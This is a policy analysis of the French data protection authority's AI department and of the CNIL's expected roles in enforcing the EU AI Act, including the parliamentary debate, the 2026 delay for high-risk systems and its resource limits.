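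The department may also have worked on other cases, but its involvement is unconfirmed. The CNIL inspected the interior ministry and several municipalities over automatic video analysis software such as BriefCam. In November 2024 it ordered the ministry to comply with the law, after finding that required documents were missing and that facial recognition had been used in an isolated case. It also issued orders to six municipalities that had installed software to analyse people's behaviour in the street in real time, which the law did not allow. The CNIL's annual report for 2024 describes these cases without mentioning the AI department.

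In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, in cooperation with the CNIL, fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions about drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. It is not known whether the AI department helped. The complaint was more than two years old when the CNIL created the department, so other staff must have done the early work.

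The lack of public credit is weak evidence that the department did little. Others issue the orders and sanctions, so one of its specialists could explain a system to the investigators without the department's name appearing in the published decision.

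## Did the department prepare the CNIL for the EU AI Act?

When the CNIL told the AI department in 2023 to prepare for the AI Act, nobody knew what part the CNIL would play in enforcing it. Three years later, the government had chosen the CNIL for a large share of the work. The department had prepared the CNIL well for the parts closest to the GDPR, but much less for the main new task, checking AI products.

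### Four roles

In the annual report published in May 2026, Marie-Laure Denis listed four roles that the government had given the CNIL "subject to confirmation by Parliament". The CNIL shares three of them with other bodies, mainly the DGCCRF, the state's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, and Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online communication. Denis had described this division of roles to deputies on 17 December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025). The Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026) records senators' debate on it on 17 February 2026.

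| Role | Legal basis | Areas covered | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | GDPR | AI systems that use personal data | No other French authority |
| Checks on prohibited uses | AI Act, plus a French law naming the enforcers | Social scoring, real-time remote biometric identification and others | DGCCRF, Arcom |
| Fundamental rights authority | Article 77 of the AI Act | High-risk systems that may threaten people's rights | Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman |
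| Market surveillance authority | AI Act, plus the same French law | High-risk systems in biometrics, employment, education, migration, law enforcement and democratic processes | DGCCRF on some work matters, Arcom on democratic processes |

The first role is the CNIL's existing job. In the second, the CNIL would enforce only some of the AI Act's bans. Under the government's plan, the DGCCRF would enforce the ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Arcom the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerability. The ban on real-time biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd as people walk past, has exceptions, and the deputy Guillaume Kasbarian described the CNIL's task there as regulating those exceptions.

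Denis described the third role as raising the alarm. It gives the CNIL a way to act even when another body supervises the system.

The fourth role is the largest. In September 2025, the economy ministry published a draft naming 17 market surveillance authorities. It gave the CNIL 15 uses of AI to oversee, the DGCCRF 14 and Arcom seven, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on AI-Regulation.com. The DGCCRF and Arcom would share almost all of theirs with at least one other authority. Most of the other 14 authorities would keep to products and sectors they already knew. For example, the medicines agency would check medical devices, and the banking and insurance supervisor would check systems that assess whether someone can repay a loan. The highest courts would oversee AI used in judging, so that no outside regulator would examine judges' work.

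### Checking products

Denis told the deputies that market surveillance was "a form of regulation by product", like the regulation of medicines or toys. Suppose 200 employers buy the same software to rank job applications. Under the GDPR, the CNIL would usually start with an employer and ask why it uses the applicants' data, what it told them and how long it keeps their files. As a market surveillance authority, it would start with the software, where a design fault would affect all 200 employers. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively control them, so the CNIL would have to judge whether a recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking.

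Existing product regulators have routines for this kind of work. The DGCCRF tests goods sold on online marketplaces. It found anomalies in 85 per cent of the targeted products it tested, according to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a summary of a bill adapting French law to EU rules. The bill would let the DGCCRF order a marketplace to take down offers of a dangerous product within two working days. The agency that manages radio frequencies uses accredited laboratories to check equipment.

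The CNIL has inspectors, but its closest equivalent to a product test is the PANAME library, which checks a trained model for personal data. A recruitment system could pass that test and still rank applicants badly.

Denis wrote that the CNIL already issued guidance, advised organisations, inspected them and imposed sanctions under the GDPR, but that market surveillance put it "in a different role". It would also have to certify some organisations' compliance. She said the short-term challenges were to adapt the CNIL's way of working to this "new profession" and to learn to apply the AI Act in practice.

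### The law naming the authorities

The AI Act gave EU governments until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but France missed the deadline. The ministry published its draft on 9 September. The government initially included the designations in that year's bill adapting French law to EU rules. It withdrew them from the version it submitted to Parliament, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*.

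When the Senate's economic affairs committee adopted the bill on 4 February 2026, the bill's article on AI stated only that AI systems were subject to the AI Act. According to the Senate's summary, the committee expected the government to add the authorities by amendment and considered it "indispensable" for the full Senate to debate them.

The debate came 13 days later, but it was hurried. Marie-Lise Housseau, the senator responsible for this part of the bill, said France could not apply the AI Act because it had not designated the competent authorities. She called the government's scheme complex but coherent. The Senate adopted a government amendment that let the CNIL monitor compliance in its field and impose sanctions, along with the amendments for the other bodies. Vincent Louault voted for the package but complained that the government had tabled twelve amendments without an impact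 assessment. Catherine Morin-Desailly, who sits on the CNIL's college, regretted that senators had discovered the proposal so late and said she would have liked a proper discussion of it, including at the CNIL.

The Sénat's record also shows that the division of work was still changing. The ministry had wanted the DGCCRF and Arcom to share the AI Act's transparency duties, but senators gave them to Arcom alone. They also required the CNIL, when it consults Arcom, to send the information Arcom needs, even if it is confidential. The minister, Sébastien Martin, had asked them to withdraw that change so the government could work on it before the bill reached the National Assembly.

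Accounts published in May 2026 differ on how far the CNIL's designation had progressed. In the CNIL's annual report, Denis wrote that Parliament still had to confirm the roles, and the secretary-general and his deputy wrote that Parliament was examining the scheme. Elsewhere, the report described the CNIL as officially designated in 2025 as a fundamental rights authority, with further powers expected in 2026. *Annual report* (2026), a CNIL web page summarising the report, said the CNIL was "already designated" to monitor prohibited uses and "should soon be designated" for certain high-risk systems. MLex's news article *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) called the CNIL "the designated supervisory authority under the EU's AI Act".

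Denis's version is the most reliable for the market surveillance role, because Martin had told the Senate that the designations required a law. For the same reason, the web page's "already designated" for prohibited uses is doubtful, and may refer to the government's choice rather than a legal power. Even the designation on fundamental rights was incomplete in February. The government had asked to decide by ordinance, without a further vote on the details, how such authorities could use their powers under the AI Act. Senators refused and told it to put the rules in the bill.

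In May 2026, the CNIL had its full GDPR powers and was formally a fundamental rights authority, but the other two roles still depended on a parliamentary vote. Parliament may have passed the law since.

### A delay for high-risk systems

The EU also gave the CNIL more time. The strict duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to meet them were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of changes known as the Digital Omnibus, and the EU institutions negotiated the AI part quickly so that they could postpone some duties before the August deadline, according to a Sénat report.

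The new regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay mostly affects the CNIL's fourth role, as a market surveillance authority. Makers of recruitment software, for example, do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, so the CNIL has less to enforce. Its work on personal data continues as before.

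The timing had worried senators in February. Morin-Desailly asked twice whether the government's amendments allowed for the changes under negotiation, and whether it made sense to legislate then. Martin replied that he could hardly answer while the talks continued.

### How ready was the CNIL?

The CNIL's leaders had good reasons to call it prepared. Denis told the deputies that the CNIL had expertise "notably thanks to" the AI department. As evidence, she cited the support that the CNIL had given, at Parliament's request, to the companies that supplied camera software for the 2024 Olympic Games. This work gave the CNIL direct experience with makers of AI products, although she did not say how much of it the department had done.

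The Olympic experiment also shows the limits of that experience. The software analysed live images to detect events such as a person falling or a vehicle going the wrong way, without facial recognition. The CNIL carried out about ten checks during the Games, on this software and on other matters such as the QR codes for entering venues, and more afterwards. Its findings concerned data protection, namely that the authorities had used the data as the law intended and had deleted it. An independent committee, to which the CNIL appointed two people, evaluated the experiment. According to Denis, between 50 and 70 per cent of alerts were false in some uses, such as detecting weapons or falls, while the software was more reliable at detecting people entering forbidden areas. A market surveillance authority has to deal with such results itself.

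In 2025 the CNIL set up an internal working group to prepare for the new role. The group learns from existing market surveillance authorities and works with the other bodies the government was considering. The CNIL has also studied in detail how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The working group was a sensible way to gain experience the department lacked. The CNIL set it up more than two years after creating the department, so the earlier preparation had probably concentrated on AI and data protection.

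Housseau expected the CNIL to be operational quickly, but she was relying on its representatives, who had told senators that it already had specialised AI teams. Morin-Desailly agreed that the CNIL had planned ahead, but she sits on its college. She added that the question of resources remained open.

The main counterargument concerns resources. Denis wrote that the department's six people would need reinforcement, and that its work on guidance would continue but was "no longer sufficient". The CNIL's budget was €30.2 million in 2025. Denis told the deputies that the budget had been stable since 2024 and that staff numbers had changed little, although new EU laws on online services, data sharing and political advertising had given the CNIL more tasks. She said the AI Act would probably have a greater impact than any of these laws, and she was concerned that the CNIL could not fully meet the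 demands on it without more resources.

The CNIL must also divide its staff between AI and other work. It received 20,150 complaints in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before. In 2026 it planned to devote half of its inspections and enforcement to data security, after a record number of data breaches. Its secretary-general and his deputy wrote that the budget did not allow staff numbers to grow in proportion to the work, so the CNIL had begun setting stricter priorities in autumn 2025.

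The government plans to let all the authorities draw on technical experts at PEReN and ANSSI, the state bodies that also work on PANAME. When senators asked about resources, Martin pointed to this kind of pooling and did not promise new posts. The CNIL also hopes to work more with data protection officers, the staff who oversee compliance inside companies and public bodies. In its 2025 study with the labour ministry and the officers' professional association, 60 per cent of officers said they were often involved in AI projects, but they also said they strongly needed support and training.

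Pooled experts can test a system, but the CNIL needs its own lawyers and AI specialists to decide what it should tolerate in recruitment or border control. A team of six is small for handling 15 uses of AI on top of the requests it already receives from colleagues.

### Did the department win the CNIL these roles?

Denis saw the four roles as recognition of the CNIL's expertise and of its work since 2023. That may partly explain them, but the AI Act had already steered governments towards data protection authorities for some uses.

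Two deputies, Bothorel and Travert, made this point in an amendment to a different bill, on simplifying economic life. The Senate had added wording about the CNIL's role, "notably on algorithms and artificial intelligence". *Amendement n° CS560* proposed deleting it as premature, because the AI Act already partly defined that role and set out the precise situations that concerned data protection authorities. The deputies withdrew the amendment before it was discussed, but a National Assembly committee adopted a similar one in March 2025. Terlier and Bothorel (2025), in *Amendement n° CS224*, argued that the AI Act divided responsibility among several national authorities.

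The Conseil d'État had also recommended the CNIL as AI supervisor before the department existed. The government's scheme mostly assigns each field to the authority its companies already deal with, which would have favoured the CNIL in biometrics and policing even without the department. The department probably mattered more where the government had a real choice, because having one made it easier to argue that the CNIL could do the job. Housseau's remark about specialised teams is the clearest sign of this, though she offered it as a reason to expect a quick start, after noting that the CNIL's areas were those where rights and freedoms were at stake.

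### Should a data protection authority regulate AI?

The oldest argument for the CNIL is consistency. In 2022 the Conseil d'État warned against making companies answer to two authorities for the same system. The 2026 scheme recreates some of that risk because it involves so many authorities. Housseau therefore supported an amendment that lets them exchange information, so that no two of them pursue a company for the same offence.

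Independence is a further argument, and it is strongest when the state is the user. Police forces and border services use some of the systems the AI Act treats as high-risk, and a ministry directorate would find it awkward to sanction another ministry. Senator Alexandre Basquin made a related argument about another EU law, which covers data from connected devices. He feared that the telecoms regulator would treat privacy as an economic matter rather than one of public freedoms, and wanted the CNIL to assist it. Housseau answered that the telecoms regulator would handle data from machines such as milking robots, and that the CNIL would remain responsible wherever personal data was involved. The Senate rejected Basquin's amendment.

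Critics of a strong CNIL worry about its effect on innovation and public services. Kasbarian asked Denis how regulation could let the French AI industry grow at least as fast as its neighbours'. Another deputy, Éric Pauget, complained that the state paid for towns to install number-plate readers while the CNIL stopped municipal police from using them.

Denis replied to Kasbarian that the CNIL aimed to support innovation with the necessary safeguards. She also denied that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She said that most of the AI Act did not yet apply, and that Europe had only 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, while the United States had 50 per cent. That is a fair answer about the past, but it doesn't show how the CNIL will treat a start-up once the high-risk duties apply.

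The CNIL has no experience with lifts, pressure equipment or medical devices, which is an argument against having it enforce the whole AI Act. An AI component in a lift, for example, is mainly a safety problem. The government's scheme therefore leaves such products with the bodies that already check them.

Others wanted a new institution. The CSNP (2024), an official advisory commission on digital and postal affairs, recommended an independent national authority for AI. In the Senate, Thomas Dossus asked whether a dedicated authority would have been better than about fifteen bodies with overlapping tasks. He then proposed a compromise involving five existing regulators, with the CNIL responsible for personal data. He withdrew the proposal but warned that a sector-by-sector approach would soon reach its limits with a technology used everywhere.

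The scheme's success will depend heavily on coordination. The DGCCRF is due to lead this on operational matters, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises is due to lead it on strategy. Denis wrote that the CNIL had once enjoyed "a sort of monopoly" in its field, and that working with other regulators would now require robust procedures, many of which did not yet exist.
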